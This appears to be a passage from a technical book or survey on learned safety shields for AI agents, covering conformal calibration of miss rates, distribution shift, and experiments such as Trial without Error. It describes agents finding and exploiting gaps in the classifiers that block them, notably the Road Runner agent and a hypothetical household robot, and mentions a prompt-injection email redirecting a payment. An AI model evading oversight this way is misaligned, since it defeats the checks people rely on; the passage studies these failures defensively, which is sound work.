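A fully permissive shield must leave plans A, B and C alone. If the robot proposes the harmful action in the hall, it may be following plan B, so the shield has to allow the action. If the robot proposes it in the kitchen, it may be following plan C, so the shield has to allow it there too. But then a robot following plan D always causes harm. To stop plan D, the shield must block the harmful action in at least one room, which interferes with plan B or plan C. The robot visits only one room per run, so the shield cannot determine what it would have done in the other.

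With a limit of zero, the conflict disappears because plans B and C are then over the limit too. This is why the older shields could offer both guarantees. The theorem applies however the shield is built, because Heck and colleagues define a shield as any rule that takes the history and the proposed choice and returns the choice to execute. That includes a classifier with perfect judgement.

A shield must give up some safety or some freedom, and they describe several ways to choose. An optimistic shield assumes that the robot would have acted as safely as possible wherever it did not go. It never interferes with a safe plan, but it lets plan D through. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the places the robot did not go. It keeps every agent within the limit, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a shield with zero tolerance. A saturated shield falls between the two.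 It stays within the limit and could not permit any further plan without exceeding it. In the two-room house, one saturated shield permits the harmful action in the hall and blocks it in the kitchen. Another splits the allowance, letting the robot choose the harmful action with a probability of up to 0.3 in the hall and 0.7 in the kitchen.

They prove that saturated shields always exist but have no general algorithm for computing one. They can, however, approach one step by step. The procedure starts with the zero-tolerance shield and goes through a log of choices that agents made in particular situations. For each choice, it calculates the highest risk any agent could reach if the shield permitted this choice as well as everything it already permits. If that risk is within the limit, the shield permits the choice from then on. At every stage, the shield is safe for the whole run.

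The same procedure works without a log if the shield updates between runs, but not during them. Suppose the shield in the two-room house updates in the middle of a run. If the robot starts in the hall and proposes harm, the shield can update to allow that choice, since the total risk is only 0.5. If the robot starts in the kitchen, the shield can allow the harmful choice there for the same reason. Each updated shield is safe on its own, but the robot now causes harm in every run.

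In one simulation, a delivery drone that ignored safety hit something in 24 percent of runs, against a limit of 20 percent. The zero-tolerance shield prevented every crash but allowed only 21 percent of the drone's choices. A δ-shield that works with a fixed surplus instead of a factor allowed every choice, so the drone still crashed in 24 percent of runs. The shield built from logs allowed 66 percent of choices and kept the risk at 20 percent, while the version that learned between runs allowed 54 percent of choices and kept the risk at 16 percent. When the drone moved at random, however, the new shields allowed no more than the zero-tolerance one (72 percent), while the δ-shield allowed 84 percent and happened to stay within the limit. The new shields typically needed about 40,000 construction steps to approach their full permissiveness.

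Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield, which keeps a running budget of acceptable risk, is another way to limit risk over the whole run. An earlier paper with the same lead author, *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025), gave a strict guarantee during and after training by adding information to the state and restricting the agent's actions. All of these methods require the probability that each action leads to harm, or at least a bound on it. A classifier's score for the neighbour's drill is not such a probability, so the designer of a learned shield has to derive any guarantee from examples.

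### What a clean test establishes

Suppose testers present a shield with 300 dangerous actions and it blocks them all. They can then rule out high miss rates. If the true miss rate is b, the chance of a clean result in n independent cases is (1 − b)ⁿ. The largest b that still gives a clean result at least 5 percent of the time is the 95 percent upper bound:

(1 − b)ⁿ = 0.05, so b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

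If a classifier has no misses in 300 independent test cases, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 1 percent. The bound falls to 0.3 percent with no misses in 1,000 cases and rises to about 1.6 percent with one miss in 300.

These bounds are less reassuring once we account for k. A shield that passed 300 tests without a miss may still have a miss rate of 1 percent. At that rate, the chance of at least one miss in 100 forbidden proposals is 63 percent, as at the start of this section. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would have to find or stage about 30,000 dangerous cases and see no misses. That may be feasible for text, where testers can write cases easily, but hardly for a robot arm near people.

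The calculation assumes that the designer fixed the shield before the test. If the designer sees the 300 scores and then lowers the threshold until the shield catches everything, the clean result no longer provides the same evidence, because any classifier can pass such a test. One method, however, relies on choosing the threshold from the examples.

### Choosing the threshold from dangerous examples

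The method is conformal calibration. The designer takes n dangerous examples that played no part in training the classifier, and records their scores. Suppose the threshold is the lowest of these scores. The shield then misses a new dangerous case only if that case scores lower than all n examples. If the new case comes from the same source as the examples, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores, so it comes last with probability 1/(n + 1) at most. Therefore

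promised miss rate = 1/(n + 1)

and to promise 1 percent the designer needs 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.01, or n ≥ 99. With more examples the threshold can be higher. If it is the j-th lowest score, the promise is j/(n + 1), so 599 examples allow the designer to promise 1 percent with the sixth-lowest score as the threshold, which blocks fewer harmless actions.

With 98 examples even the lowest score promises only 1/99, slightly more than 1 percent. The shield would have to block some cases that score below every example, and since the classifier's scores give no clue where the unseen dangerous cases lie, it would be blocking blindly. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, show what this costs. Any warning system that works from the ranking of scores, and promises a miss rate of ε for every possible source of cases, has a false-block rate of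 at least 1 − (n + 1)ε. For 1 percent and 49 examples, this means stopping at least half of all harmless actions. (The bound they prove for their own algorithm is slightly looser than the one above, and by it 99 examples are just too few.)

Luo and colleagues used the method to warn drivers. Their system raised an alarm if a program predicted that another car would come too close. They set the alarm threshold using 50 to 70 dangerous situations from a public collection of driving scenes, taking one trajectory from each scene so that the examples were not near-copies. Over 100 random splits of the data, the miss rate stayed within the promised limit and false alarms were well below 1 percent. A second system predicted when a robot gripper would drop an object. With a promised miss rate of 5 percent, it missed 5 percent of drops and raised false alarms for 11 percent of good grasps. Allowing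 a 10 percent miss rate reduced false alarms to 4 percent.

They then replaced the gripper's score with random numbers. The guarantee about misses still held, but the system raised an alarm for 90 to 95 percent of the good grasps. So the guarantee doesn't show whether the classifier is any good, because a bad one meets it by blocking nearly everything.

Conformal calibration on 30 dangerous examples can guarantee a miss rate of at most 5 percent, yet a test with no misses on 30 examples leaves an upper bound of nearly 10 percent. The results are compatible because the test bound applies to one particular shield, while the conformal guarantee is an average over all the sets of examples the designer might have drawn. A shield calibrated on an unlucky set can therefore miss more than 5 percent.

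The spread is easy to calculate when the threshold is the lowest score. The shield's true miss rate exceeds x only if none of the n examples came from the lowest-scoring fraction x of dangerous cases, which happens with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. With 99 examples, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds the promised 1 percent is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37 percent, and in about one calibration in 20 it exceeds 3 percent. A designer who wants to be 95 percent sure that this shield misses at most 1 percent needs 299 examples, the same number as in the clean test. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes both versions for monitors of language models, and notes that the stronger one leads to a more cautious threshold and usually needs more examples. The stronger version seems to me the better choice for a shield that a household buys once, because the household depends on a single calibration rather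 than the average of them all.

The statistical guarantee holds for each new case taken alone, but Luo and colleagues point out that failures may cluster. This matters little to a single driver, who will probably never face two such emergencies, but it matters to a company with a large fleet. If one car's alarm fails in some unusual condition, the other cars' alarms may fail in it too. Luo and colleagues found little sign of such clustering in their driving data.

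### Promises about averages

Since 2025 researchers have calibrated many kinds of safety filter in this way. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), people watched a robot and stopped any run that looked unsafe, and a classifier learned from the moments when they stepped in. This method suits rules nobody can write down, such as how a surgical robot should handle soft tissue, and the calibrated warning system has a guaranteed miss rate.

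But the guarantee covers dangerous cases as a whole, and a shield can meet it while missing nearly all cases of one kind. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) shows how this happens. The robot was a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze. It planned with a world model, a learned simulator that compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers. In each episode a block stood at a random place, and the robot could detect it only through the camera. The researchers compared three classifiers: one that used the world model's numbers, one that used them after the world model had also been trained on safety labels, and one that processed the images itself and was trained only on safety labels. They set all three thresholds from 598 dangerous examples, for a guaranteed miss rate of 2 percent.

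| Classifier reads | Miss rate, all dangers | Miss rate, dangers due to the block | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate image reader | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% |

All three meet the guarantee equally well. But the ordinary world model had discarded the information about the block when it compressed the image, so the first classifier gave nearly the same score whether or not the block was in the way. It met the limit by rejecting many harmless moves, near the walls and elsewhere, and still let through about one in seven of the collisions that the block caused. Better training of the classifier could not have helped, because the information was already missing from its input.

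The promise also covers only one step. Mootz and colleagues prove that, if braking always keeps the ball in its safe region, the probability that an action takes the ball out of that region is at most the promised value. Over many steps, this probability accumulates like any other.

For an office assistant, the danger often sits in one part of an action. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, describe an agent that pays an invoice after reading an e-mail in which hidden text names a different account. An outsider's text may reasonably influence the body of a reply, but not the recipient of a payment. Recipients and similar fields made up about 12 percent of all the fields in their data. If a shield promises that at most 1 percent of all fields will carry a harmful change, every one of those changes could be in a recipient field, and then

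harmful changes among recipients ≤ 1% / 0.12 ≈ 8%

In one set of tests, a single threshold with a budget of 10 percent let through harmful changes in only 2.9 percent of fields, but it let through every attacked recipient field. Rahman and colleagues therefore calibrate a separate threshold for each type of field. With a budget of 1 percent for recipients, the measured rate was at most 0.3 percent for each of six language models. By their measure, though, this method's usefulness was only 9 to 15 percent, compared with 23 to 43 percent for the single-threshold method that exceeded the budget by the most. The score behind these results was also computed with access to the attacker's text, which a working shield would not have. Dividing the examples by field type also leaves too few of some types. Passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in any calibration set, far short of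 the 99 needed, so the method has to pool them with other high-risk fields.

The choice of which rate to limit also matters. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield for agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. A trained model scores each step, and a calibrated threshold decides whether the phone executes it or a second model picks a response, such as asking the user. The guarantee limits the share of proposed steps that are both harmful and executed. If that limit were 1 percent, the 10,000 actions from the earlier example would meet it without any shield, because only 0.1 percent of them are dangerous. A limit on the miss rate avoids this problem because it counts only dangerous actions. For the same reason, it still holds when the frequency of danger changes, as Luo and colleagues confirmed by altering the share of unsafe examples in their driving data.

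### When the agent learns around the shield

Everything since the clean test rests on the assumption that the dangerous cases the shield will meet resemble those used for the test or the calibration. For conformal calibration, the exact requirement is exchangeability, meaning that all orderings of the calibration examples and the new case are equally likely. This is weaker than independence, but distribution shift among the dangerous cases breaks it, because the new case is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

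Changing the agent is enough to void the statistical guarantee, even if the environment stays the same. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their shield on random pushes of a ball, then let a planner steer the ball. With the best classifier, the planner reached its goal as often as without a shield (72 percent of episodes) and hit a wall in 6 percent of episodes instead of 37. This result is encouraging, but the guarantee doesn't cover it because a planner proposes different actions from a random policy. They leave an extension to planners for future work.

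A learning agent is harder still, because it changes in response to the shield. The household robot did this when it drifted from handbags to chargers, and in a 2017 experiment with Atari games, a real agent found the errors of the classifier that was blocking it. Statisticians call the general pattern feedback covariate shift. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) defines a multi-step version, in which the kind of case that comes next may depend on all the data so far, but the correct label for any given case stays the same. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) explains that ordinary calibration fails there because each update of the agent depends on past observations and also determines which ones come next.

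How bad can it get? Let p(x) be the share of case x among the dangerous cases in the test, q(x) its share among the dangerous cases in use, and m(x) the chance that the shield misses it. The tested miss rate b is the sum of p(x) × m(x) over all cases. If ρ is the largest value of q(x)/p(x), called the density ratio, then

miss rate in use = Σ q(x) m(x) = Σ [q(x)/p(x)] p(x) m(x) ≤ ρ × b

For the robot, chargers rose from 10 to 90 percent of the forbidden proposals, so ρ is 9. The tested miss rate was 10.5 percent, so the bound is 9 × 10.5 = 94.5 percent. The actual miss rate was 54.5 percent, so the bound is loose here, but it holds even if we don't know which objects the shield gets wrong. Rahman and colleagues' result about recipients has the same form. If all the harm moves into a field type that makes up 12 percent of the total, the ratio is 1/0.12.

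The bound is useful when the shift is small. If nothing becomes more than five times as common as it was in the test, a tested miss rate of 1 percent means at most 5 percent in use. At 5 percent, a miss becomes more likely than not after 14 dangerous proposals. The bound is useless against an agent that proposes only the forbidden actions the shield lets through, because this makes those actions 100 times as common as in the test and raises a 1 percent miss rate to 100 percent. It also gives no guarantee if a kind of danger appears that was absent from the test, because the ratio of its frequency in use to its frequency in the test is infinite.

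Researchers have tried several repairs. Feng and colleagues give more weight to calibration examples from apps that have become more common. If banking apps supply 1 percent of the examples and 10 percent of the steps in use, each banking example counts ten times. This corrects for a change in which apps people open, but not for a change in how the agent behaves inside the same app. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reweights the calibration data to account for its influence on the choice of policy. This requires some knowledge of how likely the old and new policies are to take each action, which an agent's developer may have but the buyer of a separate shield probably does not.

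Another approach adjusts the threshold for switching to a safer controller while the system runs. After each step, *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) compares the safety value that a learned function predicted with the value the function gives once the next observation arrives, then updates the threshold. This guarantees a limit on the average rate, over time, of actions that the learned function itself rates as unsafe. The guarantee does not cover harmful actions that the function wrongly rates as safe, and a low long-run average still allows a serious failure, such as a fall down the stairs, on the first day.

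The simplest repair is to calibrate again whenever the agent changes. Luo and colleagues consider this practical because their method needs only a few dozen dangerous examples. That is plausible for a warning system in a car, but less so for an agent that proposes 10 dangerous actions in every 10,000. Collecting 99 new examples would take about 99,000 actions. Somebody would have to check the actions the shield allowed as well as those it stopped, because the errors the agent has learned to use are all among the allowed ones. Until the new threshold is ready, the shield keeps using the old one.

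## Experiments with learned blockers in games and on robots

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a program could learn a game by trial and error without making a single catastrophic mistake. Such a program learns only from its own mistakes, so somebody else has to stop it the first time. A person did this at first, and then a classifier that had learned from the person took over. In the Atari game Road Runner, the agent found the classifier's errors.

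### A person teaches the Blocker

One of the researchers oversaw the agent for about four and a half hours as it played a slowed-down game. When the agent proposed an action the overseer considered unacceptable, the overseer blocked it, the game received a safe action instead, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers recorded every screen, every proposed action and whether the overseer had blocked it, and used these records to train the Blocker, a convolutional neural network that takes the screen and the proposed action and returns a danger score. The game then ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours without the overseer, while the Blocker checked every action.

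The researchers wanted a miss rate as close to zero as possible and accepted false blocks to get it. Their method starts with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raises it until the agent can learn the game.

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so Saunders and colleagues designated certain events as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases a bird, it must not lose a life on the first level. A player can prevent each of these at the last moment, by moving up, holding fire or running away. They left out catastrophes such as losing a point in Pong, where the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. As a result, the overseer needed no skill at the game and the Blocker needed no lookahead. The experiment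 did not test rules like the water tank's, where the valve opens seconds before the overflow.

The replacement for a blocked action differed from game to game. In Pong it was always "up". In Space Invaders it was the agent's own action without the shot, so an agent that proposed to move left and fire just moved left. In Road Runner no action was sent to the game, and the agent took its penalty and chose again. The Blocker in Road Runner always permitted the action it scored lowest. This rule keeps the agent from getting stuck, but it lets a dangerous action through if every available action is dangerous.

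Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but at the lower rate an agent still dies about 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

### Why penalties alone did not work

To test whether the blocking was necessary, Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received the same kind of penalty for a catastrophe but were no longer blocked after the overseer left. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward an agent could earn in a game, so causing a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. The algorithm for Space Invaders clipped all rewards to plus or minus one, which ruled out such a large penalty. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but their catastrophe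 rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the games.

With the Blocker in place, a trained Pong agent still proposed to enter the forbidden zone about once in 100 games. This may have been because the agent chose its moves partly at random, or because it kept learning, which can overwrite earlier lessons in a neural network (catastrophic forgetting). The researchers tested these explanations by removing the randomness, the learning, or both.

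| Agent in Pong | Attempts to enter the zone per 100 games |
|---|---|
| Random choices, still learning | 1.2 |
| No random choices, still learning | 7.9 |
| Random choices, learning switched off | 0.3 |
| No random choices, learning switched off | 0 |

Only switching off the agent's learning helped reduce its attempts at forbidden moves. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a forbidden move kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. An agent that avoids a hazard stops collecting examples of it, so it gradually forgets to avoid the hazard and tries again. The total number of forbidden moves it proposes therefore keeps growing as long as it is learning. At one attempt per 100 games, a Blocker that misses 1 percent of attempts would let through about one catastrophe in 10,000 games.

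The Pong Blocker also worked with agents it had not been trained with. Saunders and colleagues tested it on agents with different network designs, one that used a different learning algorithm, and a "catastrophe loving" agent that had been rewarded for entering the zone in earlier training. The Blocker stopped every attempt to enter the zone, and all of the agents mastered Pong. This is good evidence that one shield can work for several agents when the harm is as simple as a paddle in the wrong place.

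### The agent in the top right corner

In Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment, because it then replays part of the first level, where it scores better than on the second, which takes a long time to master. Agents often discover this trick. The first Road Runner Blocker stopped the usual version of it, and the death rate stayed low for a long time, apart from a few spikes. After 16 million frames, the rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no shield. Videos showed the bird running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The researchers presume that the Blocker failed because this position looks unlike the rest of the game.

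The agent found this gap by repeating actions that the shield didn't block and that earned reward, which is also how the household robot drifted from handbags to chargers.

Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting the overseer's labeling mistakes in the 20,000 frames of training data. The retrained Blocker cut the average death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, so at least part of the earlier weakness came from these mistakes.

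The Blocker may have failed in Road Runner but not in the other two games because Road Runner had the most varied catastrophes, or because it was the only game in which the researchers saw agents benefit from one. Three games are too few to separate these explanations. The experiment with the "catastrophe loving" agent doesn't separate them either, because that agent was rewarded for entering the zone only during its earlier training. As far as the paper describes, it would have gained no reward by finding a new way past the Blocker.

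### What the watching costs

The researchers also worked out how much human time the method needs:

time = seconds per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong this gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The 166 was small because a new agent often moves towards the zone. Once it has learned to stay away, it tries a forbidden move only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would have taken 110 days of watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores many rooms and can fall off ledges, the estimate was at least a year.

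Blocking can also skew the examples used to train the classifier. In Space Invaders the agent starts on the left, and after the overseer stopped it from shooting the left barrier a few times, it stayed beyond that barrier, where it expected no penalty. It rarely went near the other two barriers, so the overseer would have needed about 70 hours to collect examples there. The researchers solved this by starting some games with the agent in the centre or on the right, which is easy in a video game. They concluded that the method as built would not scale to more complex environments.

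### Planning inside a learned model

One way to save human time is to collect better examples. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) first trained a network, called a dynamics model, to predict the next state and reward. A planner tried out random sequences of actions in this model and executed the first step of the sequence with the best predicted reward. A person watched for at most 1,000 steps, after which a Blocker took over. After 200 episodes, an ordinary learning agent replaced the planner, starting from a policy trained on the planner's successful runs. The experiments used two small grid worlds, one with fire and one with water, and the measure was how often the agent entered a catastrophic square during training.

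| Agent | Fire | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 162 | 188 |
| Ordinary learner with Blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Planner first | 49 | 100 |
| Planner first, with Blocker | 7 | 22 |

The planner and the Blocker each helped, and using both helped most. The planner's data did not clearly make the Blocker miss fewer dangerous actions, although the paper claims an advantage for the planner. Averaged over four amounts of training data, the Blocker caught 98 percent of dangerous actions when trained on the planner's data and 98.5 percent when trained on an ordinary learner's data. The planner's data did reduce false blocks. With 1,000 steps of oversight, 81 percent of blocks were correct with the planner's data, compared with 70 percent with the ordinary learner's.

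The same Blocker had caught every dangerous action in a held-out test in the water world, but the agent it protected still ended up in the water 22 times. Prakash and colleagues don't explain the difference. A likely reason is that the test cases came from the early phase, and the agent later visited squares those cases didn't cover.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, used a dynamics model for a different purpose, to give the shield lookahead. Before each action, their system runs the agent's current policy forward in the model for a fixed number of steps, and the Blocker scores every imagined step. The shield then compares the highest score with a threshold:

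p = highest average Blocker score over the imagined steps

The average is over an ensemble of separately trained networks (four dynamics models and four Blockers) to reduce the effect of any one network's errors. If p reaches the threshold, a planner looks for a sequence of actions that earns reward and avoids danger, and the system executes the first action in that sequence.

The researchers' two puck tasks show why a shield may need to look ahead. In both, a puck has to reach a target without touching a barrier. In one, it can stop within a single step. In the other, its top speed is 0.025 per step but it can slow by only 0.002 each step, so it needs about 13 steps to stop from top speed. While braking, it travels as far as it would in a little over six steps at full speed. A shield that checks only the next step would detect the barrier too late, so their shield checks ten steps ahead.

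A comparison version of Saunders and colleagues' method used the same Blocker and planner but left out the imagined steps. It worked when the puck could stop at once, but it did not protect the agent effectively in the slow-braking version or in the other three tasks, which used a simulated arm and a four-legged walker. With lookahead, catastrophes were close to zero in both puck tasks and much rarer in the rest. The full system also had a graded penalty and a bonus for safe exploration, which may explain part of the difference. Counts of catastrophes can also mislead. In one task, a standard learning algorithm had few collisions with an obstacle only because it had not yet learned to walk that far.

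The dynamics model predicts the consequences, so the human overseer only has to label the barrier itself as dangerous, which takes about a tenth of a second per label. The labelling took about three hours for the puck and the arm, and about five for the walker.

The check is weaker than the water tank's, which takes every later strategy into account. Xu and colleagues block an action when the agent's current policy, simulated for a few steps in an imperfect model, seems to lead to harm. If the simulation is too short, it can end just before a puck reaches the barrier, and the check will allow the action even if the puck is already moving too fast to stop. The researchers acknowledge that choosing the number of steps requires knowledge of the task, and they offer no theoretical guarantee.

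### Critics that learn from failures

A safety critic needs no imagined steps when it is in use, because it has learned in advance how often an action leads to failure. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one with a rule that passes the estimate back from each moment to the one before:

Q(s, a) = 1 if s is a failure

Q(s, a) = γ × average Q(s′, a′) otherwise

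Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant failures count for less. After enough repetitions, the state just before a fall has a high value, the state before that a slightly lower one, and so on. If γ is 0.9, an inevitable fall one step away scores 0.9, but one 20 steps away scores only 0.12. A threshold of 0.2 would therefore let the second case through.

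The estimate also depends on how the agent will behave afterwards. If the training data come from a clumsy agent, even a careful step looks dangerous, because that agent usually falls soon after it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic on data from an agent that the critic was already restraining. The agent draws several candidate actions, discards those whose estimated risk is above the threshold, and picks from the rest. If none remain, it takes the candidate with the lowest estimated risk.

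The agent first practised where failures were acceptable, then learned a harder task with the critic in place. In simulation, a four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second learned to walk at 0.4. It fell in about 5 percent of its attempts, while an unrestrained agent fell about three times as often. In a task where a robot hand had to turn a cube, the restrained agent dropped the cube least, but the unrestrained one became better at turning it.

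Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted probability of failure stays below the threshold under four assumptions, which they make only for the proof. The critic must be exactly right about every state and action it has encountered. The practice data must cover every state and action that comes up later. Every non-failure state must have an action that can lead to another non-failure state. Any action that can directly cause a failure must have a probability of doing so above the threshold. The household robot's polished boards would violate this last assumption, because a 4 percent chance of sliding into the stairwell is below a threshold of 5 percent.

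Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, did without the practice phase and made the critic pessimistic instead. During training, they pushed its risk estimates up for actions that the current policy would choose and down for actions already in the data, so unfamiliar actions look dangerous. They also limited how far the policy could move in one update. With a probability that the designer chooses, the new policy's chance of failure in an episode then satisfies

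failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + γe√(2d)/(1 − γ)²

The designer sets χ, the acceptable chance of failure, and d, the limit on each policy change. ζ is the sampling error from measuring the previous policy's failures in a finite number of trials. Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates danger. e is the largest average effect, in any state, that the new policy's choices have on the chance of failure.

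If γ is 0.99 and d is 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 × e. Even an e of 0.001 makes that term 1.4, more than any probability can be. The term with Δ has to cancel it, which requires the exaggeration Δ to be at least 14 times as large as e. The designer can make the critic more pessimistic, but a very pessimistic critic leaves the agent little room to explore.

The proof assumes that every update solves its optimisation problem, and it does not account precisely for a neural network's errors early in training. In five simulated tasks, the method cut failure rates by up to half compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task performance. Quite a few failures still occurred with χ set to zero. The researchers point out that some are unavoidable, because the agent learns what a failure is only by failing. The bound applies to each episode separately, so risk builds up over a long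 run even with χ at 0.03, the value used in the main comparison.

### Lookahead from camera images

Both critics relied on a signal that reported each failure, which a simulator can easily supply. A robot arm that is lifting an open bag of sweets has only its cameras and its joint sensors, and nobody has a good formula for how sweets slide in a soft bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learned everything from recordings. They trained a world model on camera images and a failure classifier on labelled images, such as sweets lying on the table. Their latent safety filter works on the world model's compressed description of the scene, which they call the latent state. With z for the latent state and ℓ(z) for the classifier's output, which is negative for a failure, the filter learns a safety value:

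V(z) = the smaller of ℓ(z) and the best average V(z′) that any action can reach

A negative V means either that the failure has already happened or that the robot can no longer avoid it. The method is the water tank's backward search, with a learned classifier in place of the specification and a learned world model in place of the list of possible transitions. Unlike the tank's shield, which assumes the worst about the environment, this formula averages over the world model's predictions. The state space is far too large to calculate V exactly, so the researchers approximate it by reinforcement learning inside the world model, where spills do no real damage. The same training produces a fallback policy that steers away from failure. The filter predicts the state after a proposed action and switches to the fallback if that state's V is too low.

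The first test used a simulated car that has to avoid a round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. Compared with the exact solution, the filter had a miss rate of about 1.4 percent and a false-block rate of about 2.7 percent over the whole range of states. The learned fallback avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states in which a perfect controller would stay safe. So even when the filter judged a state correctly, the fallback could still fail.

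In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not flag a failure until step 28, when they had fallen. Nakamura and colleagues ran 50 trials with each method, including a safety critic like that of Srinivasan and colleagues.

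| Method | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The filter did best, though 10 accidents against 18 in 50 trials is not an overwhelming difference. The critic was very sensitive to its threshold. Halving the threshold prevented three more accidents but made the arm fail to finish most of its lifts.

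Another experiment used a real robot arm and a bag of Skittles. The training data were 1,300 recordings, 150 of them showing spills. One control policy had learned to lift the bag by its closed end, from demonstrations with the opening sealed. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter it spilled in 4 of 15, and in three of those it lost a single sweet. A well-trained policy lost one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. The filter also worked for Skittles bags in new colours and a bag on a black tablecloth. It failed with at least two kinds of M&M's, in one case intervening before the spill but not preventing it. The researchers suggest that the network recognised the bags because they looked similar, but that the world model had never learned how a stiffer bag with different contents moves.

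A filter like this can protect only against outcomes that its world model can predict, so the training data must include failures. Nakamura and colleagues say that their implementation has no formal assurances, because the world model, the classifier and the safety value can all be wrong. A robot may also act unsafely when it relies on a world model's predictions outside its training data, a danger for which Mootz and colleagues cite a 2025 follow-up by Seo and co-workers. Another follow-up, *AnySafe* (2025), addresses the need to train a new safety value for every new rule. Its filter takes the rule as an image of what to avoid, which a user can supply while the robot is running. Its designers trained the filter by treating images from the world model's training data as possible rules.

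Mootz and colleagues, whose work on a ball in a maze showed that a world model can discard information a filter needs, label data for lookahead more simply. After each recorded action, they let the backup controller take over and mark the action as dangerous if the backup fails to recover. They also found a way to measure how many safe actions a filter must block when it relies on a given latent state. They group recorded actions into cells of similar actions in similar latent states. The overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with a dangerous one. If 30 of 100 safe actions do, a filter that gives one verdict per cell and misses no dangerous action in the data must block at least those 30. A trained classifier can draw finer distinctions within a cell, so it may block fewer.

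### How far the tests reach

Road Runner differs from the later experiments because its agent could earn reward through the actions the shield was meant to block. In the tasks that Xu, Srinivasan, Bharadhwaj and their colleagues used, a failure ended the episode, so the agent lost any reward it could still have earned. Such an agent tends to learn to avoid the hazard by itself, and the shield has fewer dangerous proposals to block as training goes on. The household robot is more like the Road Runner agent, because it earns reward for each item in the charity box, including the visitor's charger. The later results therefore give little evidence about how a shield performs when it blocks actions that earn reward. The tests of the latent filters were even less demanding, because none of the controllers was learning from the filter's decisions. Nakamura and colleagues used fixed policies, a replayed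 recording and a human operator, and Mootz and colleagues used a fixed planner.

Short tests can also miss failures. The first Road Runner Blocker looked sound for most of 16 million frames, so a researcher who stopped the test earlier would have reported a success. Fifteen runs on a real arm can show that a filter reduces spills, but they can't reveal an error that an agent needs millions of attempts to find.

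The harms in these experiments were also chosen to be easy to recognise. A person can see in less than a second that a paddle is too low or that a puck is inside a barrier, but finding out whether a neighbour lent a drill or gave it away may take a phone call. If each label took a minute, the formula for Pong would give 60 × 166 × 120 seconds, or 332 hours. That assumes the robot proposes to take somebody's property once in every 166 actions, and a more careful robot would take longer to supply the same number of examples. Two overseers might also disagree about the drill, which is very unlikely with the paddle.

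Above all, these harms were easy to repeat. The critics learned from simulated falls, and Nakamura and colleagues could let an arm spill sweets 150 times. Nobody can collect 150 real examples of a robot knocking a person down the stairs, so the examples would have to come from a simulator, and the filter could learn only the kinds of accident that the simulator can produce.

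## Experiments with norm classifiers in text-based games

A text-based adventure game describes a scene in words, and the player types a command such as "open window". These games can include theft, lying or a failure to help. A camera image often cannot show whether one of these has occurred, but text can state relevant facts such as who owns an object. The games suit norm classifiers, which learn from human judgements whether a described action is socially or morally acceptable, because every action is already a short piece of text.

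### Twenty-five annotated games

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) uses 25 text-based games by Infocom, a 1980s games company. Students spent six months marking every morally significant event in more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code. Each mark records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale of 1 to 3. Killing a person is a 3, theft a 2 and trespassing a 1. The students marked each act on its own, so a theft counts as bad even if a good reason outweighs it.

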